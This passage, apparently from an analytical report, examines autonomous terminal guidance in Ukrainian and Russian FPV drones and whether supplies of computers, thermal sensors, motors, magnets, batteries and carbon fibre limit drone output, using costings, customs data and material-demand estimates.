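Companies also exaggerate their drones' autonomy. The Russian manufacturer Kronshtadt has promoted swarms of cooperating drones since 2021, but Bondar found no public evidence that anyone has used them. Even for the Lancet, the share of launches with autonomous guidance is unclear. One operator described switching on a feature that takes over during the final approach. But when Ukrainian specialists examined footage of a Lancet strike that the manufacturer had publicised, they concluded that a person had probably steered the drone to the end.

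### What autonomy adds to the drone

Terminal guidance requires a small computer, a suitable camera and software. CSIS describes typical modules as smaller than a bar of soap. Some come with their own camera, while others require the maker to replace the drone's cheap analogue camera with a digital one.

Prices for autonomy modules vary by a factor of at least fifteen. The Fourth Law's module, with camera and computer, costs about $50 to $100. Auterion's contract works out at about $1,500 per module, although that may include software and support. Fitting a $75 module to each of the 3 million FPV drones that the Ukrainian army received in 2025 would have cost $225 million. At $1,500 per module, it would have cost $4.5 billion, nearly four times the price of the drones at $400 each.

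Better accuracy can offset some of this cost. According to CSIS, autonomous navigation raises the success rate of strikes from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent. Highly skilled pilots reach 30–50 percent without it. The table uses the midpoint of each range and leaves out the cost of the explosive charge.

| Drone | Price | Success rate | Cost per successful strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| No module, typical pilot | $400 | 15% | About $2,700 |
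| No module, highly skilled pilot | $400 | 40% | $1,000 |
| $75 module | $475 | 75% | About $630 |
| $1,500 module | $1,900 | 75% | About $2,500 |

On these numbers, the cheap module is worth buying for every pilot, but the expensive one barely pays for itself with a typical pilot. If guided drones made up 5 percent of launches, they would achieve about a fifth of the successful strikes.

If a $75 module really cut the cost of a strike by three-quarters, it is hard to explain why so few drones had one. Either makers could not get enough modules, or the modules worked less well in ordinary use than the interviews suggest. Some of those interviews were with companies that sell the modules.

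### Computers and memory chips

The evidence for a shortage of computers is weak, at least for terminal guidance. Tollast reports that some of the boards in use are general-purpose. For example, Russian engineers have put the Orange Pi, a cheap Chinese computer often seen as a substitute for the Raspberry Pi, on FPV drones to let them fly autonomously. Several interchangeable products are on the market, so a shortage of one would probably delay production and raise its cost rather than stop it.

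Memory is a more plausible problem in 2026, because AI data centres buy large amounts of it and compete with makers of small computers. A rough calculation suggests that higher prices alone would not stop drone makers. If memory accounts for half the price of a $75 module, which is probably an overestimate, and the price of memory triples, the module would cost $150 and the drone $550. At a 75 percent success rate, each successful strike would cost about $730, still far less than with an unguided drone and a typical pilot.

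A shortage would be more serious than a price rise, since a small Ukrainian company would be a minor customer for any memory manufacturer. There was little sign of a shortage by mid-2026. Auterion was starting its largest known delivery in July, and that month FireFly's developers said they could expand beyond 10,000 modules a month. But a company with a big government contract may get chips when smaller ones cannot, so these two cases do not rule out shortages elsewhere in the industry.

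Weapons that find their own targets may depend on fewer suppliers. The Jetson Orin in the V2U, a computer module from the American chip company Nvidia, reached Russia despite sanctions. Quantum Systems uses the same product family in its reconnaissance drones. If full autonomy needs a computer of this class, a cut in one company's supply could affect both sides in a way that a shortage of cheap boards would not.

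### Reliability, jamming, pilots and trust

Technical problems better explain the low numbers. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that both armies struggled to use machine learning in front-line drones in 2024 and early 2025. The Lancet-3's automatic lock-on reportedly had glitches. According to CSIS, sensors failed in harsh weather and software lost track of fast or camouflaged targets. Even when guidance works, it usually steers the drone to a vehicle but not to a chosen weak point, so a hit may damage a tank without destroying it. Developers also have to keep retraining the software as the enemy changes its decoys and camouflage, and Tollast says so few drones have the function because this training is complex.

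Jamming creates demand for terminal guidance, because portable Russian jammers protect a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres and the software can lock on from farther away. But fibre-optic cables also get around jamming, and both armies turned to them when their machine-learning drones had problems.

When units wanted fibre-optic FPV drones, Ukrainian factories were able to add the new component to hundreds of thousands of drones within months. The 374,000 fibre-optic drones delivered in the last nine months of 2025 were more than ten times the number of Auterion modules due that year. By September 2026 they made up 70 percent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard used, up from about a fifth (Vivdych 2026, *20% to 70%*). Installing a small computer is unlikely to have been much harder, so the main reason factories did not do so was probably low demand for the guidance available at the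 time.

The same choice is also the best available evidence of how far units trust terminal guidance. A cable lets the pilot see the target and steer until impact, while terminal guidance hands control to software that may follow the wrong object. Units that moved to cables may have preferred to keep control, or they may have found cables easier to get than working modules. The usage figures do not separate these reasons.

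Pilot shortages should increase the share of drones with autonomous functions, because according to CSIS a soldier can learn to use an FPV drone with these functions in 30 minutes to a day. Terminal guidance reduces training more than labour, because someone still has to fly each drone to the area and find a target. The Fourth Law's longer-term plan is for the pilot only to launch the drone and mark a point on the map. That could let one person handle many more drones, so a shortage of soldiers would give an army a stronger reason to adopt full autonomy than terminal guidance.

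Policy limits the strict category as well. CSIS found in interviews that Ukrainian forces intended to automate as much as possible but keep people responsible for the decision to attack. Russia kept developing and using the V2U even though it had caused civilian casualties. Two armies with the same computers could therefore field very different numbers of autonomous weapons.

### Upgrading an existing production line

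Adding guidance to a drone that already has motors, a battery and an airframe is a small change. If so, drone output limits the number of autonomous drones, and software quality determines how quickly an army approaches that limit. The Fourth Law's module fits the common sizes of FPV drone, and UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian AI Drone Maker Reveals Game-Changing TFL-1 Autonomous Drone* describes it as an add-on for other companies' models. Front-line units could do some of the work themselves, since they already take new drones apart to change the radios.

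The Molniya is the strongest example in favour. Volunteers first assembled it in garages, and reports of its use in battle date from May 2024. By April 2026, less than two years later, every mass-produced version had homing software. Adding the software did not make the aircraft expensive. The basic version reportedly cost about $300 at first, compared with around $50,000 for a Lancet, and the price rises to about $5,000 only with better optics and a satellite link for reconnaissance.

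Ukraine's drone industry is harder to upgrade because it makes so many models. CSIS reports that engineers adjust ZIR, a Ukrainian target-recognition kit, by hand for each new type of drone, which takes several weeks to a month. *Defence Forces arsenal expands with 650 new unmanned aerial systems* (2026), from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, reports that the ministry approved 650 new models of unmanned aircraft between January and September 2026, including 238 strike copters, 231 fibre-optic drones and 42 interceptors. If each strike copter model needed a month's work, ten teams would take two years to adapt them all, and by then many would be out of date.

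Adapting only the most common models would be much quicker. Buchatskiy told ChinaTalk that the biggest manufacturers make tens of thousands of drones a month. Five companies making 20,000 a month each would account for 40 percent of the 250,000 FPV drones that the army received in an average month of 2025. A few decisions by large manufacturers, or a requirement in state contracts, could therefore raise the autonomy share from a few percent to tens of percent within perhaps a year. A forecast that extends the slow trend of 2024 to 2026 could be too low.

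Total drone output is too high a ceiling for the number of drones with autonomous functions. Drones controlled through fibre-optic cables have little need for terminal guidance, so if 70 percent of a force's drones use cables, only about 30 percent are obvious candidates for it. But cables add weight and reduce range and payload, and the price of optical fibre has been unstable in 2026. If fibre became scarce, terminal guidance would be the natural substitute, and the share of drones with autonomous functions could rise quickly.

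The opposing view is that suitable sensors and computers are scarcer than airframes, so their supply limits the number of autonomous drones more tightly than total drone output does. Builders can make an airframe from foam and plywood, as the Molniya's do, but cameras are harder to replace. Tollast points out that drones with AI modules still need sensors, which makers often buy cheaply from China, and thermal cameras for night attacks are harder to obtain than ordinary ones.

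This objection is weak for daytime terminal guidance, since the drone needs a camera anyway and even the cheapest module includes one. It is stronger for weapons that search for their own targets, particularly at night, because they have to recognise them without a pilot's help. It is still uncertain how much hardware that takes. The V2U has a powerful Nvidia computer, but The Fourth Law told CSIS that its target recognition already ran efficiently on very inexpensive hardware and was in testing. If that software proves reliable, the company could use an update to turn many drones that now have only terminal guidance into autonomous weapons, and their number would depend on how many modules were already in use.

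## Where the parts come from: interviews, inventories and customs data

In 2022 Ukraine imported about 530,000 drones, nearly all of them from China, according to the Snake Island Institute's *Building the Arsenal*, a 2025 study of drone parts. By 2024 Ukrainian companies were assembling 95 percent of the drones that the defence ministry supplied. Many of the parts still came from abroad, and early that year China accounted for about 90 percent of the value of imported drone parts.

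To judge whether sensors, motors or batteries could limit the number of drones, a forecaster first has to find out who makes those parts. Manufacturers rarely publish this, so researchers have interviewed people in the industry, estimated how much of each part Ukraine makes itself, and gone through customs records.

### Asking people in the industry

Tollast spoke to his 18 specialists between May and October 2025, without a fixed questionnaire. They told him that the hardest parts to buy outside China were motors and their magnets, thermal sensors, and "mature" chips, which run most flight controllers and are made with older, cheaper processes. Interviews like these identify the parts that worry buyers but give few quantities. Some companies also withheld commercially sensitive details.

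Even a cooperative company may not know where its chips come from, because many datasheets leave out the country of manufacture. Tollast cites a 2024 survey of 200 companies that make circuit boards in the United States, in which 44 percent could not tell whether their products contained chips from Chinese factories. The European company STMicroelectronics, whose processors are common in flight controllers, has expanded its production in China, so a chip with a European brand name may also have been made there.

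The Snake Island Institute and an industry association, the Ukrainian Council of Defence Industry, surveyed 30 manufacturers and held 13 longer interviews. Twenty-nine of the manufacturers imported parts from China and 15 from the European Union. A company that buys a single Chinese chip counts the same as one that buys nearly all its parts from China. Ukraine had more than 500 manufacturers by then, and nine of the 30 made ground robots, so the survey is a rough guide to drone makers in general. The study also recommends allied investment in Ukrainian parts factories, which would benefit the association's members.

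A year later, the Associated Press published similar findings in *The not-so-secret vulnerability in Ukraine’s drone arsenal?* (Kullab, 2026). A dozen Ukrainian manufacturers said magnets, motors, chips, thermal sensors and battery cells still came largely from China. The agreement between these studies is weaker evidence because their sources overlap. Kullab quotes Tollast, and the heads of two drone makers, TAF and Vyriy, appear in both the AP story and the Snake Island study.

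### What Ukraine makes itself

The most detailed inventory comes from the Snake Island Institute and IRON, a group of Ukrainian defence manufacturers. For each part used in Ukrainian unmanned systems, Savchii and Schönborn (2026), in *Ukraine’s Defense Tech Industry*, list the share that Ukrainian companies make and the share they could make within a year.

| Part | Made in Ukraine | Possible within a year |
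|---|---|---|
| Airframes | 85% | 100% |
| Radio control links | 70% | 100% |
| Analogue video transmitters | 55% | 100% |
| Flight and speed controllers | 25% | 75% |
| Thermal cameras | 14% | 90% |
| Motors | 12% | 50% |

"Made in Ukraine" here means assembled in Ukraine. Супрун (2025), in *Americans Think These Are Cool Drones, But This Is China's Industry*, explains that the percentages cover only the "first level", the finished modules that go into a drone, not the components inside them. The Ukrainian company Tykho, for example, builds its flight controllers with a European processor, Japanese motion sensors, a German pressure sensor and a Chinese chip that displays speed and battery level on the pilot's screen. Ukrainian makers also usually order the more complex bare circuit boards from China and solder the components on in Ukraine.

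The same ambiguity explains why two accounts of a drone from Vyriy differ. Militarnyi's *First Fully Ukrainian FPV Drone Assembled in Ukraine* describes it as made exclusively from Ukrainian components, including the motors. The Snake Island study notes that the company still had to use Chinese magnets in those motors, along with some Chinese electronics.

The figure for motors can be checked against factory output. The Ukrainian company Motor-G was making nearly 100,000 motors a month in 2025. The army received an average of about 250,000 FPV drones a month that year. At four motors each, these needed about a million motors, so Motor-G could have supplied about 10 percent, close to the 12 percent in the table.

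The one-year potential is harder to believe. In 2025 the defence minister said Ukraine needed 400,000 unmanned systems a month, which would take 1.6 million motors if each had four. Making half of them would take eight factories the size of Motor-G's, and Motor-G needed a year and a half of development before it began mass production. The new factories would also need magnets, copper wire and winding machines, which Motor-G buys largely from China or other foreign suppliers.

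Ukrainian tax rules explain some of the dependence on imported parts. Drone makers can import finished parts free of value added tax and customs duty, but Ukrainian parts makers pay both on their materials, which often makes their products 10 to 20 percent more expensive. IRON's co-founder, Yuriy Lomikovsky, said drone makers would switch to Ukrainian suppliers immediately if the rules were equal. State contracts also don't allow advance payments, so parts makers have little money to build up stock, and a drone maker on a deadline buys Chinese parts that are ready to ship. Parliament could change these rules much faster than a company could build a magnet plant.

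In March 2025 a deputy minister put the average share of Ukrainian content in the country's drones at 50 percent, according to dev.ua's *We will choose the Ukrainian option, because this is our economy*. The unweighted average of the table's six percentages is 44. Neither average is much use for forecasting, because a drone with a Ukrainian frame, radio and video transmitter still can't fly without motors.

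### What the customs share measures

Customs records look like the strongest evidence because they cover a whole country and do not depend on anyone's opinion. They show a steep fall in direct imports from China.

| Period | China's direct share of imported drone parts, by value |
|---|---|
| January to May 2024 | 88.9% |
| First half of 2025 | About 38% |
| January to August 2026 | 28% |

The first two figures come from the Snake Island Institute and the third from Kullab. Most of the fall happened within about a year, after China extended its export licensing to more drone parts. Most of the remaining imports in 2025 came from the European Union.

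Kullab reports that many components recorded as coming from Poland and the Czech Republic were very likely made in China and shipped through those countries. Vyriy's founder, Oleksii Babenko, told the Ukrainian news agency UNIAN in 2025 that buying through third countries added only 1 or 2 percent to the price, although the delays were a bigger problem. With such a small surcharge, a company that loses its direct route has little reason to switch manufacturers.

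Nobody has published an estimate of how much was rerouted. China's real share in 2026 would be 64 percent if half of the 72 percent that did not come directly from China was Chinese-made, and 46 percent if a quarter was.

China's share of imports by value can also fall when the number of Chinese parts hardly changes. If an importer buys 90 Chinese cameras at $20 each and ten European ones at $200 each, China supplies 90 percent of the cameras but only 47 percent of their total value. A few expensive Western purchases can make a country look much less dependent on Chinese parts than its factories are.

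The customs records also seem to miss many parts. Ukraine's recorded imports of drone components were worth $135.5 million in 2024, when it made about 2.2 million drones. That is $62 per drone, about an eighth of the $500 that a typical FPV drone costs. Yet Ukraine imported all its battery cells and most of its motors, cameras and flight controllers. Many of these parts probably entered under other customs headings, such as batteries or general electronics, or in small parcels. China's share of those parts could be quite different from its share of the recorded drone components.

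Still, some of the decline is real. Three years ago Vyriy bought almost 90 percent of its components from China, and Babenko now says that Ukrainian companies make 70 to 80 percent of them. But his company is a leader in replacing Chinese parts, and his figure probably counts finished modules too.

### Thermal cameras

At least four Ukrainian companies make thermal cameras, and their most common models cost about the same as comparable Chinese cameras, or less in large orders. But all of them need imported heat sensors and lenses. Many of the lenses contain germanium, and China produces more than 80 percent of the world's supply.

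Andrii Taganskyi, an executive at the camera maker Odd Systems, told Kullab that Europe produces about 600,000 thermal sensors a year, while Ukraine needs an estimated 4 million. Europe's entire output would meet about 15 percent of that need, but European and American customers buy most of it. If Ukraine could get a third of that output, it would have about 200,000 sensors, or 5 percent of the estimated need.

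The 4 million is probably closer to an upper limit on demand than to current purchases. That many thermal cameras would cover every FPV drone the procurement agency appears to have ordered in the first nine months of 2026, with some left over. Savchii and Schönborn give an average price of $500 for an ordinary drone and $1,000 for one with a thermal camera, so fitting 4 million would cost an extra $2 billion. Taganskyi also sells thermal cameras, which gives him a reason to expect high demand.

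If China stopped selling night-vision sensors, Ukraine could still build as many daytime drones as before. With 200,000 European sensors, it could make 200,000 drones that see at night, so the shortage would reduce the share of night-capable drones much more than the total number of drones. The army would also ration the cameras. Ukraine made about 100,000 interceptors in 2025, only some of which carry these cameras, so it could supply interceptors first and have at least 100,000 sensors left for attack drones.

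Those would still outnumber the drones known to have terminal guidance, since the largest public order was for 50,000. The sensor gap therefore seriously threatens Ukraine's night attacks but, at present numbers, does little to limit how many drones with autonomous functions it can field. It would matter more if armies wanted hundreds of thousands of weapons that search for targets in the dark.

The table's 90 percent potential for thermal cameras is consistent with this gap only if Ukrainian companies keep buying foreign sensors, most of them Chinese. Taganskyi said of the remaining Chinese components, "Without this 5 percent, there is no camera." Designers could make lenses with less germanium, and the Pentagon's logistics agency has funded work on this, but these lenses would not increase the supply of sensors.

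### Batteries

Ukraine imports all its battery cells because it lacks the raw materials and chemical industry to make them. It also imports all its thermal sensors, but it can choose from far more suppliers of cells. Local workshops had begun assembling packs from imported cells by mid-2023, and nine of the 30 companies in the Snake Island survey make batteries. Assembling packs locally lets them adapt a pack to a particular drone and avoid paying a foreign company for assembly.

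Ukraine's imports of lithium-ion cells and packs rose from 6.1 million pieces in 2021, when the country made hardly any drones, to 11.7 million in 2022, 23.5 million in 2023 and 55.9 million in 2024. These figures count a single cell or a whole pack as one piece, and they include batteries for other products.

As a rough estimate, if each drone needed one battery and the average battery contained 12 cells, the 2.2 million drones of 2024 would have used about 26 million cells, less than half of Ukraine's imports that year. Making 7 million drones would take 84 million cells, about one and a half times those imports. Imports have roughly doubled every year, so a 50% rise over two years would be slower than the recent trend.

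Chinese companies dominate the market for the small, powerful batteries that quadcopters use. But three of the world's five largest cell makers are South Korean or Japanese, and Ukrainian companies already buy from outside China. Wild Hornets and Pawell assemble packs with Samsung cells, and Accum Systems uses Taiwanese cells. The finished packs cost $90 to $130, about the same as foreign ones, so avoiding Chinese cells does not seem to make batteries many times more expensive.

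Batteries could still be hard to obtain. In June 2026 RBC-Ukraine reported that manufacturers found battery systems difficult to source, along with navigation modules, thermal sensors and specialised chips. A Korean cell may contain Chinese materials, since China is a major supplier of lithium chemicals. If one country stopped selling finished cells, Ukraine would probably face delays and higher prices while other suppliers expanded. A ban on exporting the materials would be much harder to get around because it would affect those suppliers too.

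### How much a tenfold price matters

The tenfold price that some of Tollast's interviewees gave for non-Chinese components applies to only a few parts. DroneXL (2026) gives prices for motors, and Tollast and the Snake Island Institute give prices for electronics.

| Part | Chinese price | Price of the alternative | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight and speed controllers, as a set | $70 | $180 | 2.6 |
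| Motor | $70 | $150 (made in Ukraine) | 2.1 |
| Power transistor | $0.25 | $1.25 | 5 |
| Small connector | $0.08 | $0.50 | 6 |
| Video transmission chip | Not given | Not given | Up to 10 |
| Neodymium magnet | Not given | Not given | 10 |

The ratio of Western to Chinese prices is highest for the smallest parts. It falls to between two and three for finished modules, whose price also covers work and materials that cost about the same everywhere. The ratios for transistors and connectors are probably too high, because the Snake Island Institute compares Chinese bulk prices with what Western distributors may charge for single items. A factory ordering a million would pay less for each.

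DroneXL's motor prices can't be for a single motor on a cheap drone. Four motors at $70 would cost $280, more than half the price of a $500 FPV drone, and four at $150 would cost more than the whole aircraft. The figures probably refer to larger motors or to sets of four.

Magnets are a small part of a drone's cost, so even a tenfold rise in their price would have a limited effect on how many drones a ministry could buy. None of these researchers gives the cost of the magnets in one drone. If the four motors contain 50 grams of magnets in total, at $80 a kilogram, the magnets cost $4, and they would cost $40 at ten times the price. The drone's price would rise from $500 to $536, or about 7 percent. A ministry with $1.5 billion could then buy 2.8 million drones instead of 3 million.

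If the magnets were twice as heavy, the price would rise by 14 percent. If DroneXL's prices are for sets of four, switching from Chinese to Ukrainian motors would add $80 to each drone, or 16 percent, which is more than either increase. The Ukrainian motors would still contain Chinese magnets. The cost of making the motors would therefore be a bigger obstacle than the price of the magnets.

The calculation assumes the magnets are available. The specialist who gave Tollast the tenfold figure was describing a clause a buyer could add to an order, and the price might be quite different for a million drones. CSIS's *The Drone Supply Chain War* cites a US Commerce Department estimate that about 90 percent of the world's sintered magnets, the strongest kind, still come from China. If China stopped exporting them, buyers everywhere would compete for the remaining 10 percent, and a country could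 find itself unable to buy more at any price it was prepared to pay.

Drone makers would have an advantage in that competition because each drone needs so little magnet material. Tollast notes that a single wind turbine can contain several hundred kilograms of magnets. At the prices assumed above, a tenfold rise would add $36 to the cost of a drone but $360,000 to that of a turbine with 500 kilograms of magnets, so the turbine company would have more reason to delay its project or change the design. But drone makers would still need a supplier that can cut and magnetise the right shapes, and Tollast reports that the first orders from Europe's new magnet production would go to car makers.

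### Dependence and output

All these methods identify dependence on suppliers, which does not necessarily limit output. Ukrainian drone production nearly tripled in 2024, although China directly supplied almost 90 percent of the country's imported drone parts at the start of that year. Many factories were still short of orders and could presumably have bought more Chinese parts to fill new ones.

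The Snake Island survey comes closer to identifying limits because it covers production problems. High component costs were the most common answer, given by 11 of the 30 companies. Ten cited logistics disruptions, nine customs delays and five limited production capacity. In answer to a separate question, 12 reported late deliveries from China. But a company whose cameras arrive late can still fill all its orders from stock. To find the binding constraint, the researchers would have needed to ask each company which single input would have let it build more drones that month.

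Interviews can reveal a real shortage when someone describes having to wait or compete for parts. Oleksandr Yakovenko, the founder of TAF, was negotiating to buy the entire output of a Chinese factory that made about 100,000 motors a month, but Russian buyers bought the factory first. By contrast, a Chinese manufacturer told Babenko that Vyriy, which still relied on Chinese motors, could now order them almost without waiting, because the manufacturer's large Russian customer had bought production lines and moved them to Russia.

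## Estimates of material demand: magnets, batteries and other inputs

Interviews and customs records can show who supplies a part, but not whether the world makes enough of it. To estimate that, a forecaster can multiply the amount of a material in one drone by the number of drones made in a year and compare the result with the material's total annual supply. If drones need half of the world's supply, the material will probably limit output. If they need a thousandth, a general shortage is unlikely, although an individual buyer could still be unable to get the material.

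Ku and colleagues (2026) estimated demand for 18 materials at production rates of 1 million and 10 million units a year. They judged most of the demand manageable. The main risk they found was neodymium and praseodymium, which make up most of the rare earths in strong magnets, followed by carbon fibre and magnesium.

The CSIS article on the drone supply chain gives materials a much larger role. It argues that the next war will favour the side that can keep building drones over the side that starts with the most, and that sustained production depends on access to composites, magnets, battery materials and specialised chips. It warns that even a modest export restriction on graphite, which batteries need, could disrupt drone assembly within weeks.

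Ku and colleagues start from the quantities of material needed, whereas the CSIS analysis mostly covers how few countries process each material. A drone maker could need very little of a material and still be unable to get it.

### Magnets in a drone

According to CSIS, a small motor contains roughly 5 to 15 grams of neodymium-iron-boron magnets, so a drone with four motors has about 20 to 60 grams. MP Materials' *Project Swarm* (2026) uses 50 grams per drone as an illustrative assumption, which is near the top of that range. MP Materials mines rare earths and sells magnets in the United States, so it has a reason to pick a high figure.

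| Drones a year | At 20 g each | At 50 g each | At 60 g each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 20 tonnes | 50 tonnes | 60 tonnes |
| 7 million (Ukraine's goal for 2026) | 140 tonnes | 350 tonnes | 420 tonnes |
| 14.3 million (Ukraine's goal plus Russia's reported FPV plan) | 290 tonnes | 720 tonnes | 860 tonnes |

Ukraine's goal includes some larger drones with heavier motors, so it could need more magnet material than the table suggests. Waste would raise the total further, because manufacturers usually cut small magnets from larger blocks. If they lost half the material in cutting, 7 million drones would require 700 tonnes instead of 350.

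The number of magnets is a bigger challenge than their weight. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *Powering the Modern Battlefield* (2026) estimates that the Kolibri 10, an FPV drone from the Ukrainian company TAF, contains 56 magnets, 14 in each motor. TAF does not name its motor supplier, so the estimate assumes the usual layout for motors of that size. If the magnets weigh 50 grams in total, each weighs about 0.9 grams. Seven million such drones would need 392 million magnets, each cut, coated and magnetised to the same standard.

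### Comparing magnets with supply

Some published figures give the weight of finished magnets, and others give only the weight of the rare earths in them. A neodymium-iron-boron magnet is mostly iron. Its main compound has two atoms of neodymium for every 14 of iron and one of boron, so it is 27 percent neodymium by weight. Commercial magnets contain slightly more, roughly 30 percent rare earths in total. The 350 tonnes of magnets in 7 million drones therefore contain about 105 tonnes of rare earths. Comparing a magnet weight with a rare earth weight would overstate or understate drones' share of demand by a factor of about three.

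Benchmark Mineral Intelligence's *How many rare earths are needed to produce EV motors?* puts "rare earth demand" from electric-vehicle motors at 37,000 tonnes in 2024 and an expected 43,000 in 2025. The International Energy Agency's *Global EV Outlook 2026* puts production at nearly 22 million electric cars in 2025. Dividing the 2025 figures gives about 2 kilograms per car.

The 43,000 tonnes are almost certainly magnets rather than rare earths alone, so the drones' 350 tonnes can be compared with them directly. If those 2 kilograms per car were only rare earths, each car would have more than 6 kilograms of magnets. Neo Performance Materials, which makes magnets in Estonia, expects 2,000 tonnes of them to supply over a million electric cars, or less than 2 kilograms each, according to *Neo Performance opens Europe's first rare earth magnet plant*. Argus' *China's NdFeB output capacity to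 grow on strong demand* gives a higher forecast of more than 60,000 tonnes of magnetic material for the electric-vehicle industry in 2025.

World output is larger still. China expected to make about 300,000 tonnes of neodymium-iron-boron magnets in 2024, according to Argus' *Viewpoint*. If that was 94 percent of the world total, which is the IEA's figure for China's share of the strongest magnets, the rest of the world made about 19,000 tonnes.

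| Supply or use | Tonnes of magnets a year | 350 tonnes as a share |
|---|---|---|
| Made in China, 2024 | About 300,000 | 0.1% |
| Used in electric vehicles, 2025 | 43,000 to 60,000 | 0.6 to 0.8% |
| Made outside China, 2024 | About 19,000 | 1.8% |
| Europe's expected output, 2025 | 2,000 | 17.5% |

At 2 kilograms per car, 350 tonnes of magnets would supply 175,000 electric cars, about three days of world production. MP Materials expects drones to become one of the largest consumers of high-performance magnets. At the company's assumption of 50 grams per drone, manufacturers would have to build 860 million drones a year to use as much magnet material as electric cars did in 2025.

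Drones would take a much larger share of magnet output if fewer suppliers were available. Tollast and the drone expert Michael Dewhirst estimate that the drones Ukraine and NATO countries have announced could require about 576 tonnes of magnets a year by 2027, enough for 11.5 million drones at 50 grams each. Those 576 tonnes are almost 30 percent of the 2,000 tonnes that Tollast gives as Europe's expected output in 2025.

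Those 2,000 tonnes look like capacity rather than output. They match the initial capacity of Neo's new plant at Narva, which was starting up in September 2025 and was due to begin commercial production in 2026, according to Project Blue's *Neo Performance Materials opens Narva NdFeB magnet production facility* (2025). The 17.5 percent therefore probably understates how hard it will be for European drone makers to get local magnets, especially as car makers are first in line for them.

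### Testing a larger estimate

The same calculation can be done in reverse to check published estimates of magnet use. S&P Global's *Drones emerge as the fastest-growing REE demand segment* (2026) reports an estimate from the market intelligence platform Rare Earth Exchanges that drones used 3,000 to 8,000 tonnes of rare-earth magnets in 2025. At 50 grams of magnets per drone, that would be enough for 60 to 160 million drones.

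Ukraine and Russia together made a little over 8 million drones in 2025, if the Ukrainian estimate of Russian output is right. Those would have needed about 400 tonnes, so other drones would have to account for at least 2,600 tonnes more.

Farm drones are the most likely to account for the gap because they carry heavy tanks and have much larger motors. In late 2024 the Chinese company DJI claimed that 400,000 of its agricultural drones were in use worldwide, though Tollast advises against taking that figure at face value. Even if manufacturers built that many in a single year, with a full kilogram of magnets in each, they would use 400 tonnes. Another 10 million camera drones with 20 grams each would add 200 tonnes and bring the total to about 1,000 tonnes, a third of the lowest figure in the estimate. The weights and the number of camera drones are guesses, but they would have to be far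 too low to close the gap.

S&P Global's accompanying figure for the drones' share of total rare-earth demand, about 3 percent, does not fit either. Between 3,000 and 8,000 tonnes of magnets contain 900 to 2,400 tonnes of rare earths. At 3 percent, total demand would be only 30,000 to 80,000 tonnes, but China's magnets alone contained about 90,000 tonnes of rare earths in 2024. The percentage may have been calculated by dividing a weight of magnets by a weight of rare earths.

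A few hundred tonnes for military drones is more plausible, though nobody has measured it. Ryan Castilloux, managing director of the consultancy Adamas Intelligence, estimates that all American defence uses together consume tens to hundreds of tonnes of magnet rare earths a year. In the firm's *REEs in Defense*, he calls any attempt to break this total down by application for a particular year "a fool's errand", because contractors keep the information secret.

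### Battery cells

Battery demand is easier to estimate because manufacturers publish battery capacities. TAF's standard Kolibri drones carry between 0.18 and 0.66 kilowatt-hours, according to Benchmark Mineral Intelligence. The Kolibri 10 has 24 cells that hold about 0.44 kilowatt-hours. If all 7 million drones in Ukraine's goal had that battery, they would need 3.1 gigawatt-hours of cells a year. The annual total would be 1.3 gigawatt-hours with the smallest Kolibri battery and 4.6 gigawatt-hours with the largest.

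World demand for batteries passed 1,500 gigawatt-hours in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global Critical Minerals Outlook 2026* (2026). Even the highest of the three figures is about 0.3 percent of that. The middle one is enough for about 52,000 electric cars of the average size sold in China, fewer than the world makes in a day.

Benchmark Mineral Intelligence estimates that all military drones needed 1.7 gigawatt-hours of batteries in 2025. That is 0.21 kilowatt-hours for each of the 8 million drones that Ukraine and Russia made, close to the battery capacity of the smallest Kolibri. Either most drones were much smaller than the Kolibri 10, or the firm counted fewer drones. The difference hardly matters for world battery supply, because even twice the estimate would be less than a quarter of one percent of it.

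The number of cells per drone matters more for Ukraine's imports than for world supply. The rough estimate of 84 million cells for 7 million drones assumed 12 cells in each. With 24 cells each, as in the Kolibri 10, the drones would need 168 million, three times the number of cells and packs that Ukraine imported in 2024. The world could easily supply them, but importers would have to find sellers and the money to pay them.

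Battery cells are not all interchangeable. More than half of the batteries in electric vehicles now use lithium iron phosphate, which is cheap but stores less energy per kilogram, and most car cells are flat-sided blocks. The Kolibri 10 probably uses small cylindrical cells with a nickel-rich cathode, the positive side of the battery. According to the IEA, nickel-based and other chemistries made up a little under 45 percent of the 1,200 gigawatt-hours installed in electric vehicles in 2025, or about 540 gigawatt-hours. The 3.1 gigawatt-hours would be less than 0.6 percent of that. It would be a larger share of cylindrical cells alone, but these remain common in American electric cars, and Panasonic of Japan is a leading maker.

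The nickel chemistry also makes drone batteries easier to buy outside China than cheap car batteries. China makes nearly all lithium iron phosphate, the cathode material in cheap car batteries, while South Korean companies also supply nickel cathodes. By the end of 2025, factories worldwide had a stated capacity of more than 4,000 gigawatt-hours of cells a year, far more than customers bought. New factories often take more than five years to approach their stated capacity, so the real surplus is smaller, but it is still enormous compared with what drones need.

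Armies buy too little to have more than a slight influence on prices. Benchmark Mineral Intelligence estimates that defence accounts for 0.2 percent of the world's lithium-ion battery demand, and that the lithium, cobalt, nickel and graphite in all defence batteries are worth about $200 million. Drones account for just under 40 percent of defence battery demand, so the materials in their batteries would be worth around $80 million.

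A rise in mineral prices would still be affordable. Minerals make up about a quarter of the cost of a battery cell, according to the IEA, so tripling their price would raise the cost of cells by about half. A $110 drone pack would then cost at most $55 more, adding 11 percent to the price of a $500 drone. Rare earths make up about 40 percent of the cost of a magnet. If a drone has $4 worth of magnets, tripling the price of rare earths would add $3.20.

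### Carbon fibre and other materials

The second risk on Ku and colleagues' list is carbon fibre, which is set in resin to make most small drone frames. World output was nearly 150,000 tonnes in 2025, according to CSIS. If each frame needed 300 grams of fibre, 7 million drones would use 2,100 tonnes, or 1.4 percent of that output, more than ten times the drones' share of the world's magnets.

Even so, carbon fibre is probably the smaller of the two risks. Japan and the United States are major producers alongside China, and builders can often use other frame materials, as the Russian makers of the Molniya did with foam and plywood. CSIS is mainly concerned that fibre producers cannot raise output quickly in an emergency. This is a bigger problem for large military aircraft, which need aerospace-grade fibre from a few companies, than for single-use quadcopters.

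The same goes for several other materials in the CSIS analysis. Titanium, magnesium castings and the most sensitive infrared detectors matter for big reconnaissance drones and their engines. A cheap FPV drone has electric motors, little or no titanium, and a much simpler camera. A country could therefore run short of materials for expensive drones and still make as many cheap ones as before. A forecast that treats all drones alike would miss this.

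### Control of one processing step

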